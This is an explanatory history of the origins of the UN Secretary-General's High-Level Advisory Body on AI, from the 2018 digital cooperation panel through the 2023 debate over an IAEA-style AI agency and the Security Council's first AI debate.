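# How the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI came about, 2018 to October 2023

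## How the idea of a UN advisory body on AI arose and stalled, 2018–2022

On 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts, to recommend how countries might govern AI together. Its members served in a personal capacity and could advise but not regulate. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), traces the body back to a proposal of 2020. Guterres formally needed nobody's permission to carry out that proposal, but he took more than three years to do so.

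### Who can create what at the UN

The Secretary-General is the UN's "chief administrative officer" under its Charter and runs its staff, the Secretariat. He can appoint envoys, advisers and panels of experts without a vote. Such a panel can study a question, publish its findings and make recommendations, which governments are free to ignore.

An agency with powers over states, however, needs a treaty that states negotiate and ratify, because inspectors need a legal right to enter a country and rules bind only the states that have agreed to obey them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which became part of the debate on AI in 2023 as a possible model, was created this way in the 1950s.

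The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has a vote, offers a middle option. It approves the UN's budget and can set up bodies by resolution. It later established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested parties, through resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a note on the Dialogue's plenary sessions. The Dialogue has no power over states either, but it has a standing that a panel appointed by the Secretary-General lacks, because the member states created it themselves.

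A body created by the Secretary-General is quicker to set up and much less contentious than one created by resolution, but it depends entirely on one office. When the Secretary-General did not create the AI body in 2021 or 2022, no resolution had set a date for it, and no government had formal grounds to complain.

### The Panel and the roundtables

In July 2018, Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Its 20 members served in a personal capacity, and its chairs were the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. It covered digital technology as a whole. In June 2019 it submitted its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, with five sets of recommendations on the digital economy, skills and institutions, human rights, security, and global cooperation.

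The Panel made one recommendation on AI, number 3C, in the human rights part of its report. Guterres summarised it a year later in the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020; the Roadmap). The Panel wanted AI systems whose decisions can be explained, and it wanted humans to be accountable for their use. It called for audits and certification to check the systems against engineering and ethical standards, and it opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. It also wanted governments, companies and others to think through together how such standards would work.

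In that summary, the Panel discussed institutions for digital cooperation in general and did not call for an advisory body on AI. It sketched three possible structures, including a stronger version of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. It also accepted that the Secretary-General might appoint an envoy on technology.

EuroDIG, the European forum on internet governance, found that its respondents to the Panel's report generally wanted to improve existing frameworks and were averse to creating new ones or giving intergovernmental organisations more to do. They were commenting on digital policy in general, so this is weak evidence of views on AI, though it fits the modest form that the AI proposal eventually took.

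The UN then contacted its member states and more than 300 organisations about the recommendations. According to the Roadmap, over 100 sent feedback, while the recommendation on AI "elicited hundreds of responses". The two figures seem inconsistent, and Guterres did not explain how his staff had counted. Fabrizio Hochschild, his Special Adviser on the UN's 75th anniversary, coordinated the work. The Government of Finland promised a "substantial financial contribution" to the secretariat that would run the consultation. Secretaries-General often have to raise money this way when they act without the General Assembly.

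Groups of experts, the roundtables, worked through the recommendations. "Champions" led each group, and the UN selected them for their experience, their earlier dealings with the Panel and their diversity of region and sector. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, was one of the champions for AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Global AI governance at the UN*, the institute writes that it recommended the advisory body together with five others:

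- the governments of Finland and France
- UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture
- UN Global Pulse, an innovation team within the UN
- Hochschild's office

A UN list of the roundtables from April 2020 also includes the institute among the champions. The institute has been less consistent about the date. *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026), a paper for the institute, dates the institute's selection to 2021. The earlier date makes more sense for the recommendation itself, because the roundtables supplied input for a report dated 29 May 2020.

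The institute shared the lead with two governments and several parts of the UN, and it is hard to tell how much of the idea was its own. The institute's page gives three aims for the body: to build capacity for AI around the world, to bring in countries missing from global discussions, and to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. These aims match, almost word for word, those in *Artificial Intelligence*, the United Nations' one-page summary of the Roadmap's AI plan. Both evidently go back to one text, but neither page identifies the champion who drafted it.

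### What Guterres promised in June 2020

Guterres launched the Roadmap on 11 June 2020 as a report to the General Assembly (A/74/821). On AI, he saw "a gap in international coordination, collaboration and governance", which he broke down into three problems in paragraph 56.

One was that developing countries were largely absent from the prominent forums on AI, or had a weak voice there, even though they stood to gain a great deal from the technology. In a footnote he gave the examples of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, led mainly by like-minded governments, and the Partnership on AI, a separate organisation that brought its corporate founders together with civil society groups.

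Another problem was coordination. Guterres counted more than 160 sets of ethical and governance principles for AI, from organisations, countries and international groups, with no common platform to connect them.

The last was capacity, as public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee AI or put it to good use. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, already held a yearly AI for Good summit with this in mind. Guterres thought building capacity would take a broader and more systematic effort.

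All three concern who takes part in governing AI and how well equipped they are. He mentioned deepfakes and lethal autonomous weapons a few lines earlier, and repeated his call for a ban on the weapons, but he did not design the advisory body around them. Little of the 2023 argument about very powerful AI systems appears here.

The proposal is in paragraphs 88 and 89. "I intend to establish a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation", Guterres wrote. The members would be states, UN entities, interested companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. Their main job would be to advise him and "the international community" on AI that is trustworthy, safe, sustainable, respectful of human rights and good for peace. The body "could" also be a place to share good practice and discuss technical standards and compliance, and it could publicise the work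 of other UN entities. He added that it should take account of existing mandates, which in UN language reassures agencies such as UNESCO and the ITU that nobody would take over their work.

In 2020 Guterres listed states and institutions as the body's members, but he gave no number of members, no chair, no budget and no date. The people who joined in 2023 served as individuals instead, and *Governing AI for Humanity* states that they did not represent their organisations. Choosing which governments and companies get a seat is awkward, and that may have made the 2020 version harder to set up, but no UN document from the period gives this as a reason.

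The phrase "I intend" drew attention at the time. Jovan Kurbalija, who had helped to run the Panel's secretariat, ranked the Secretary-General's promises by strength of commitment in eTrade for all's *Digital Roadmap*. He put a coalition on digital inclusion first, for which Guterres had written "I will establish", and the AI body fourth.

Little can be read into the words "I intend" alone, because Guterres also used them about the Technology Envoy, his planned representative on digital technology, and he filled that post within a year. The difference may be that he gave a date for appointing the Envoy, "in 2021", but none for establishing the AI body. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, seems to have read the two promises this way. In its news item, it treated the appointment of an Envoy in 2021 as settled, but wrote only that the Secretary-General "plans to establish"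 the AI body.

The verbs Guterres chose in the Roadmap were a poor guide to what would happen. The inclusion coalition had the firmest wording, but in April 2021 UN staff were still working out the concept for it, and their next progress update, in July 2022, contains nothing about it. Meanwhile, Guterres was about to set up a high-level panel to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, although he had written in the Roadmap only that he supported such measures and intended to carry them out "as appropriate".

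### The delay

The UN's web page on its *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* lists two progress updates, only one of which mentions the AI body.

The first update, the United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (April 2021), reported that consultations on the body "continue", including on an online platform. Governments, civil society groups and UN entities had held a series of discussions on AI in 2020, and the UN had published a guide to existing AI strategies and ethics codes. But the update, published ten months after the Roadmap's launch, contains no list of members, no terms of reference (the document that fixes a body's tasks, size and deadlines) and no target date.

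The second update, also titled *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2022), dates from July 2022. It does not mention the advisory body, and it mentions AI in only one sentence, inside a long quotation from another report by Guterres.

In between, the leadership of the office responsible had changed. Early in 2021 Guterres made Hochschild his first Technology Envoy and gave him an office. Digital Watch, a service that tracks digital policy, lists carrying out the Roadmap first among the office's duties. By May 2021 Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an Assistant Secretary-General, was speaking for the office as its Officer-in-Charge, according to a United Nations (2021) summary of a meeting that month. Neither progress update explains the change.

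The UN eventually advertised the job. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, published a joint position that welcomed the open call and asked for a transparent selection. Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, took up the post in July 2022. Like Kurbalija, he had helped lead the Panel's secretariat.

Although it had no permanent Envoy for more than a year, the office could probably have set up an advisory group had Guterres pressed for one. It got a fair amount done in those months. It set targets with the ITU for internet access by 2030. It also worked with the UN's economic and social department to survey digital projects across the UN system, and received over 500 entries from more than 40 entities. The vacancy may still have contributed to the delay. The dates fit, and a temporary head has less authority to start something new,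 particularly something that needs governments and companies to agree to take part.

There is better evidence that priorities had moved. By July 2022 the office was coordinating preparations for a Global Digital Compact, an agreement among member states on digital technology that Guterres had proposed the year before. Staff had formed internal working groups, helped with regional consultations and opened a website for public submissions, and they expected the Roadmap's roundtables to feed into the Compact. This shift of work is documented, but the UN did not announce in either update that it had dropped or postponed the plan for an AI body. That the Compact pushed the plan aside is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one.

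### *Our Common Agenda* and the boards with similar names

The Global Digital Compact came from the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a report on reforming international cooperation that Guterres published that September. Member states had asked him for recommendations a year earlier, in their declaration on the UN's 75th anniversary. The report lists its key proposals under twelve headings, one of which is digital cooperation. The Compact appears there with six aims, such as connecting everyone to the internet and protecting data. The last is "Promote regulation of artificial intelligence".

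In the longer version in paragraph 93, Guterres listed a series of internet issues and then added that the Compact, which did not yet exist, "could also promote regulation of artificial intelligence" to keep it in line with shared global values. AI also appears elsewhere, for example in paragraph 41, alongside gene editing, as a technology that humanity will have to manage over several generations. The list of key proposals contains no advisory body on AI. In paragraph 62 Guterres wrote that better governance of global public goods "does not require new institutions", but he was making a general point and probably not judging the 2020 plan.

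The change from the Roadmap to the Compact also altered who could act. Guterres could appoint advisers on AI at any time, but states had to negotiate the Compact themselves, and they were in no hurry. In November 2021 the General Assembly welcomed *Our Common Agenda* "as a basis for further consideration by Member States". The UN's Economic and Social Council repeated the phrase in its own resolution (ECOSOC, 2022). According to the July 2022 update, talks on the Compact would begin only after the Assembly's president had appointed diplomats to lead them.

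In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres proposed two advisory boards that are easily mistaken for the AI body. One was a board that former national leaders would head, with the task of finding out where the governance of global public goods most needed improvement. It became the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism. The other was a revived version of the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which had existed under his predecessor, Ban Ki-moon. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first report IISD covered in July 2026, is a later body that can also be confused with the AI body.

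| Body | Origin | Who created it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism | *Our Common Agenda*, 2021 | Guterres, 2022 | Global public goods and cooperation between states |
| Scientific Advisory Board (revived) | *Our Common Agenda*, 2021 | Guterres, August 2023 | Science and technology in general |
| High-Level Advisory Body on AI | The Roadmap, 2020 | Guterres, October 2023 | International governance of AI |
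| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Digital Compact, 2024 | General Assembly, 2025 | Scientific evidence on AI |

People trace the AI body to *Our Common Agenda* partly because of the similar names and partly because Guterres brought the plan back in May 2023 in a paper on the Compact titled *Our Common Agenda* Policy Brief 5. The brief "elaborates on the ideas first proposed in Our Common Agenda", according to its introduction as reproduced in Digital Watch's *A Global Digital Compact*. That is accurate for the Compact, but the advisory body came from the Roadmap, which appeared fifteen months before *Our Common Agenda*.

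## The 2023 revival of the plan and the case for an agency like the IAEA

### What Policy Brief 5 proposed

Guterres revived the plan for an AI body in Policy Brief 5, which the UN dated 25 April 2023 and released in May. ChatGPT had been public for about six months, and he wrote about AI with far more alarm than in the Roadmap. In paragraphs 26 to 30 he argued that governments were too slow and too compartmentalized to keep up, and that companies were racing to sell AI before its outputs were explainable or reliable. He expected cheap, believable disinformation and feared that work would change faster than institutions could adapt. He was also concerned that states might use AI in surveillance, court cases and war without safeguards to keep those uses lawful. He warned of "global harms that we cannot mitigate" and called self-regulation by industry "not enough".

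The proposed remedy was mild. Paragraph 53 lists things that "Member States should" do, including establishing a high-level advisory body for AI. It could include experts from member states, UN entities, industry, academic institutions and civil society groups. They would meet regularly to review the rules that regions, countries and companies were developing, and suggest how to make these compatible with one another and with human rights. They could publish their conclusions and recommend "options for internationally agreed measures and standards".

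The membership is close to that of 2020. The big change is in who would establish the body. In the Roadmap, Guterres had written that he intended to do so himself.

The paragraph also places the body within the "Global Data Compact", apparently by mistake. Elsewhere in the brief, that name refers to a separate agreement on data that states might adopt by 2030. Guterres almost certainly meant the Global Digital Compact, since paragraph 65 describes the AI body as part of the arrangements for carrying out that compact.

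Paragraph 53 also contains three ideas that have no counterpart in the Roadmap's plan for the body. Guterres asked states to launch a joint research effort with industry to make AI safe, interpretable and "aligned with human values". He also asked them to consider requiring that a minimum share of AI investment go to governance and alignment, and to consider a fund for research and preparedness on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The idea for the fund came from the Board on Effective Multilateralism. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) quotes the Board's recommendation in full. The Board mainly wanted states to agree on a timeline for common AI standards, and added only that this "could also be linked to a fund". Guterres did not name a sum or a donor.

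Some civil society groups found the proposal too weak. IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on digital policy, wrote in Bot Populi that aligning AI with human rights "surely needs more than an 'advisory' mechanism". It argued that large companies ran their models across borders "with impunity", and that guidance without international rules would change nothing. It also feared that companies would capture any forum they shared with governments, so it wanted a clear separation between the roles of states and everyone else. If that fear is right, giving a mixed body binding powers would make matters worse. But binding rules need negotiation between states, which is the slowest route.

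Global Partners Digital's *Food for thought* (2023) makes the narrower criticism that the brief's recommendations on AI refer to "human values" instead of international human rights law. The criticism is fair of the research effort but less fair of the advisory body, whose advice on standards was supposed to take "universal human rights and rule of law frameworks" into account. The group also disliked the Digital Cooperation Forum, which Guterres had proposed for following up on the Compact, because it would duplicate the Internet Governance Forum. Governments worried about duplication too. In the European Union's *Secretary-General's presentation of 3 'Our Common Agenda' policy briefs* (2023), the EU's ambassador welcomed the attention to AI but suggested strengthening existing institutions such as the ITU and UNESCO. He did not comment on the advisory body.

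### Why Guterres did not wait for the Compact

Member states were due to adopt the Compact at the Summit of the Future in September 2024, so a body created under it could hardly start for another sixteen months, and only then if the negotiations went well. Guterres could avoid the wait by appointing the members himself, but then no state would have voted for the body.

He chose to do so within weeks. He presented the brief to member states on 5 June 2023, a date that the UN Sustainable Development Group's *Shifting our future away from total breakdown* confirms. "We will start work on this body by the end of this year", he told them, according to the United Nations' *The Secretary-General remarks at the launch of three policy briefs*. He also said that the brief "reiterates my proposal", without mentioning that he had just asked the states to do that work.

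He also gave the body a new task, to present options for the international governance of AI, possibly including an "AI Accord" connected to the Compact process. "We" is vague and "start work" could have meant only preparations, but the task makes little sense unless the body existed before states had finished the Compact. The task also changed the body's role from a standing exchange of experience to advice that fed into a negotiation.

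A week later, on 12 June, he was clearer. He told reporters, "It's my intention to create a high-level advisory body", and said he would do so immediately after the September summit on the Sustainable Development Goals. His wording changed little after that. According to Hassan (2023), he spoke at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 6 July of a body "that I am planning to establish". A United Nations text of his speech to the Security Council on 18 July has "I am convening".

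Guterres did not say on 5 June why he was taking the decision back from the states. The most likely reason is timing. The British government was planning a summit on AI for the autumn, and Guterres said on 12 June that such a summit "must be preceded by serious work", for which the Compact would have come much too late.

### OpenAI's proposal and the press conference of 12 June

The idea of an international agency for AI came from outside the UN and was already circulating by April 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact*. The 41 participants, from 25 organisations, favoured a body like the UN's climate panel, but a footnote mentions existing proposals for an "International Atomic Energy Agency for AI" that could "in theory" have enforcement powers.

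OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made the idea famous. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023 (the historian Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). On 22 May, Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems.

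Under the proposal, an international authority would oversee any AI project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, the processing power used for AI. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers complied with safety standards. It could also restrict how widely they deployed a system and set levels of security. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then put it into law.

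OpenAI wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Models below the threshold would not need such licences or audits. The company judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the rules would not have covered its own products at the time.

Guterres responded to the idea on 12 June, at a press conference about disinformation. A reporter asked whether the UN should use the September gathering of world leaders to start discussing AI. Guterres described his plans for advisory boards, then said that if member states took the initiative, he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*.

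When a reporter asked how he pictured it, he replied that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". He praised the IAEA as a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" with "some regulatory functions", and called it "a model that could be very interesting". He did not mention inspections or thresholds.

Press reports differed on how far Guterres supported an agency. A Reuters story, which ran as Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* and The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, said he had "backed a proposal by some artificial intelligence executives". Both versions include his remark that only states could create the agency, but their opening sentence ties him to a plan whose details he had not endorsed. The Associated Press's *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a 'monster' of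 hate and lies* (Lederer, 2023) was closer to the transcript, reporting that he would "react favorably" to an agency. VOA's *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI* describes him as "open to the idea" and explains that he lacked the authority to create an agency.

Altman and other experts had recently joined a meeting of Guterres's senior managers. Guterres told the reporters that developers themselves were asking for regulation, but that it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean".

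Guterres's other answers that day fit the IAEA model rather poorly. Inspectors need settled rules to check against, and he called it "practically impossible" to fix a lasting regulatory framework for a technology that changes so quickly. He preferred codes of conduct and other non-binding norms that governments, companies and scientists would keep revising, with treaties for a few red lines such as a ban on autonomous weapons. He was probably drawn to the IAEA's expertise more than to its inspectors.

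### How the IAEA works

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Afina and Lewis (2023) describe the two jobs its statute gives it in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for Chatham House, a London research institute. The agency promotes nuclear energy for peace, health and prosperity, and tries to ensure that nobody diverts its help to military purposes.

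The second job works much like an audit. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check that the declaration is both correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same distinction between correctness and completeness to AI. Inspectors count and measure the nuclear material and follow it through each facility. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), seals, cameras and tamper-evident devices support this accounting. To find undeclared sites, the agency takes environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material, and studies satellite images.

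If a state's figures do not add up, the IAEA first asks the state to explain. It can then repeat its measurements, sometimes by stopping a production line for a recount, or request wider access than it normally has, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes. The agency cannot impose penalties itself, but its Board of Governors can report a state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

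Afina and Lewis judge this record "extraordinarily successful", except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They add that in North Korea the agency discovered violations but could not help reverse them. A writer for Lawfare is more cautious, and argues that any IAEA for AI must allow for difficulties like those with Iran, Syria and Russia. Inspectors can detect a violation, but what happens next depends on the great powers, which for AI would include the countries with the leading developers.

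### What would inspectors inspect?

An AI agency could probably find out whether a company was training a very large model, because this takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Finding out whether the model is dangerous is much harder. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), there is no equivalent for AI capabilities, so an agency modelled on the IAEA could have the same structure but lack the knowledge it needs to work. OpenAI's list of functions for the agency covers both tasks, but in the same text the company called making superintelligence safe "an open research question", so inspectors in 2023 would have had no proven safety standard to apply.

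Afina and Lewis concluded that IAEA-style verification, which relies on tracking nuclear material, would not work for AI. Nuclear weapons require plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar special materials, which leave measurable traces, so a regime can control the weapons by controlling access to the materials. AI is "essentially software-based and general-purpose", and open-source models make it even harder to contain.

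The usual reply is that compute can take the place of fissile material. OpenAI had already suggested tracking compute and energy use, and Afina and Lewis themselves conceded that training can require supercomputers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that advanced chips, like nuclear material, have civilian and military uses, are expensive to produce, can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are not radioactive, so detectors at a border will not find them. And anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, can copy them without limit.

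Setting a threshold for inspections would also be difficult. The IAEA uses "significant quantities", such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235. PRCP, a research centre in Prague, argued in 2024 that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target", since better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspect more and more developers.

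It is also unclear what the threshold should represent. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, AI's strategic value rises continuously, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or does not.

So compute is a good answer to Afina and Lewis for the training of the largest models, as long as that takes scarce hardware, but a poor one for models already released or stolen.

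Later researchers have often borrowed the IAEA's methods without claiming that AI and nuclear technology are alike. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the agency's overlapping checks as a model for monitoring compute, because a state that evades one check may still fail another. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and found that many uses of the comparison do not depend on close similarity. Researchers can use it to find concepts, learn which approaches failed and open ambitious proposals to discussion. These uses are a reasonable defence of the comparison as a way of thinking, but a weaker case for building a similar agency for AI.

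### What would states get in return, and how soon?

States accept nuclear inspections partly because they get something in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA safeguards. In exchange, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology.

OpenAI's text contains restrictions but no such offer. An offer could include access to chips, models or training. Hatz describes a later proposal, "Chips for Peace", that would share AI's benefits among participating states and withhold key inputs from the rest. Such an offer might appeal to the developing countries whose absence from AI governance had worried Guterres in 2020. Its value to them would depend on what they can already buy or download without accepting inspectors.

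The terms also have to look fair to rivals. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to research that Hatz cites. China could have the same suspicion of an AI agency designed around a threshold that only a few companies, most of them American, can reach.

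The IAEA also gained its powers slowly. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The treaty that made inspections a general obligation for countries without nuclear weapons came eleven years after the agency was founded. The agency's board did not approve the Additional Protocol until 1997, after the failure in Iraq. The protocol gives inspectors wider access in states that agree to it.

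People have drawn opposite conclusions from this history. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats it as encouraging, since an AI agency could also begin with modest powers and add to them, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to the IAEA. CNAS's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), published the day after Guterres's press conference, argues from nuclear history that building such an institution fast enough is "likely a pipe dream". The pessimistic view is stronger if OpenAI is right that AI might exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, because an agency that grew at the IAEA's pace would still lack its main treaty by then.

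States can move faster when they agree on the danger, and the critics of June 2023 were strongest on this point. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and on what it consists of. Nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world, he wrote, and work to find out had to continue. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, a summary of his article, adds that private companies dominate AI. Afina and Lewis went further and saw "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI. They feared that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harm to minorities and people in developing countries.

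The Baruch Plan failed even though the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 had shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do. According to a reading of nuclear history that Hatz reports, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of the weapons. In June 2023 governments had no comparable agreement on AI. Compute tracking could give an agency a way to check on states, but it gives states no reason to let the agency in.

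The same critics viewed Guterres's more modest plan more favorably. For the release of AI products, Afina and Lewis suggested something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits and risk assessments as a product reaches more users. Internationally, they wanted an agency inspired by the climate panel to give governments reliable evidence for negotiations. The agency could be new or grow out of the ITU, and they said it would take the Secretary-General's advisory body for AI "one step further".

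## The Security Council debate on AI of 18 July 2023

### How the meeting came about

Guterres took the idea of an AI agency to the Security Council five weeks after telling reporters that he liked it. The Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for peace and security. Five of its 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats and can veto its resolutions. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

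The United Kingdom held the Security Council's rotating monthly presidency in July 2023 and used it to call the Council's first formal meeting on AI. According to Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023), the meeting seemed to be part of a wider British campaign on AI, which included the safety summit planned for later that year. In an interview for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), the British deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, said he wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI", but he did not propose any system of oversight, despite the article's title.

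Neither did his ambassador, Barbara Woodward, in the concept note she circulated to guide the discussion (S/2023/528). In *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, Woodward (2023) listed ways AI could help the UN, such as monitoring ceasefires and forecasting where people will flee. The risks she listed included cyberattacks, disinformation and help with designing weapons of mass destruction. She suggested that the Council take account of AI in its mandates and resolutions, and asked how it could better monitor the risk of AI worsening conflicts.

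The Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, and it can set up working groups. A permanent agency like the IAEA would still have needed a treaty. But Britain had planned only a briefing, where members listen to invited speakers and then make statements. Two weeks earlier, Security Council Report had written that "no outcome is anticipated". The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) (S/PV.9381) shows that the debate lasted two hours and ten minutes and ended without a vote. The Council adopted no resolution or joint statement.

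James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the debate. Security Council Report had expected briefings from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese technology. Besides Guterres, the speakers were instead Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Each pair combined a Western developer with someone involved in Chinese AI, so the balance was probably deliberate.

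### Guterres's speech

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said that attackers were already using AI against critical infrastructure and the UN's peacekeeping and humanitarian operations, though he gave no example. He thought generative AI could be "a defining moment for disinformation and hate speech". He also worried about malfunctioning systems, surveillance, and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons or biotechnology, and he repeated developers' warnings of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". His Roadmap three years earlier had mostly been about who takes part in governing AI and whether they have the skills. The speech still mentioned the skills gap, but after a long list of dangers.

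He then explained why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already public, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace". Critics of an AI version of the IAEA had made similar points in June. Guterres still welcomed calls "from some Member States" for a new UN entity inspired by the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The new entity would help countries benefit from AI, limit the risks, and "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance".

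He did not name the states. Digital Watch's *Act now as digital technologies affect us now, says UN Secretary-General* lists the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, among the supporters of a watchdog in June, but Cleverly did not call for one in the debate.

Guterres then said that, "as a first step", he was convening a high-level advisory board on AI. It would report on "the options for global AI governance" by the end of the year.

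### What an aviation or climate model would mean for AI

ICAO and the IPCC are both much weaker than the IAEA. Governments created ICAO through a convention in 1944, and its 193 member states use it to agree on technical standards for civil aviation, which they then write into their own rules. ICAO describes interpreting and implementing the standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities". A state can depart from a standard, but Article 38 of the convention requires it to notify ICAO. ICAO also carries out audits, but Impactpool's *ICAO*, a profile on a jobs site, describes it as "not a global regulator". Much of the pressure to comply comes from other states, which can refuse to recognise an aircraft's airworthiness certificate if the issuing country's requirements are below the international minimum.

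In the same month as the debate, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described a possible AI counterpart in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Their "Advanced AI Governance Organization" would set safety standards for advanced models, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They expected it to struggle to keep its standards up to date and to give states a reason to join. Following the aviation model, countries could create such a reason by closing their markets to AI from places that ignore the standards. This may be harder to enforce for AI, because officials can ground a plane when it lands, while a model can reach its users over the internet. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Trager and others propose an International AI Organisation with similar functions that could be part of the UN or independent of it.

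The IPCC assesses research and does not set standards. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write the reports, thousands of other experts review them, and representatives of the 195 member governments take the major decisions. The IPCC (2024) calls its assessments "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". Its reports draw on published literature, and it does not conduct research, run models or take measurements of its own (IPCC, 2024).

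An AI version would tell governments what researchers know about the technology's capabilities and risks, and where they disagree. Ho and colleagues warned that such a "Commission on Frontier AI" would have little research to assess and would have to resist becoming politicised. Companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, whereas climate scientists can publish the temperature record. A panel that read only published work would learn about an unreleased model only when its developer chose to disclose something.

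ICAO's audits could be a model for checking whether governments supervise their AI companies properly, which is easier than testing the AI models themselves. A panel like the IPCC would not check on anyone. Neither would come close to an inspectorate. Guterres did not explain which features he wanted from each organisation, though his "mechanisms of monitoring" suggest the IAEA or ICAO, and his hope that the entity would "gather expertise" suggests the IPCC. Mixing them is reasonable, and Hatz found several proposals that do so. Mixing them also meant that states with very different institutions in mind could all agree with Guterres.

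### Clark and Zeng

Clark argued that governments could not leave the development of AI "solely to private-sector actors", including his own company. The two main dangers he saw were that a system that helps a biologist might also help someone build a biological weapon, and that developers did not understand their systems well enough to predict how they would behave or how people would use them. He asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of labour that companies can sell at the speed of a computer and that gives them growing political influence.

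Clark proposed testing as the remedy. He said there were no standards or even best practices for checking the most advanced systems for misuse, discrimination or safety, so companies knew far more than the governments trying to regulate them. He predicted that failed approaches would begin with "grand policy ideas" unsupported by measurement. Clark did not mention Guterres's proposed entity, but the warning applies to it too, since its inspectors would need tests. Anthropic had an interest in how governments chose to test its products, but that does not invalidate his point about the lack of standards.

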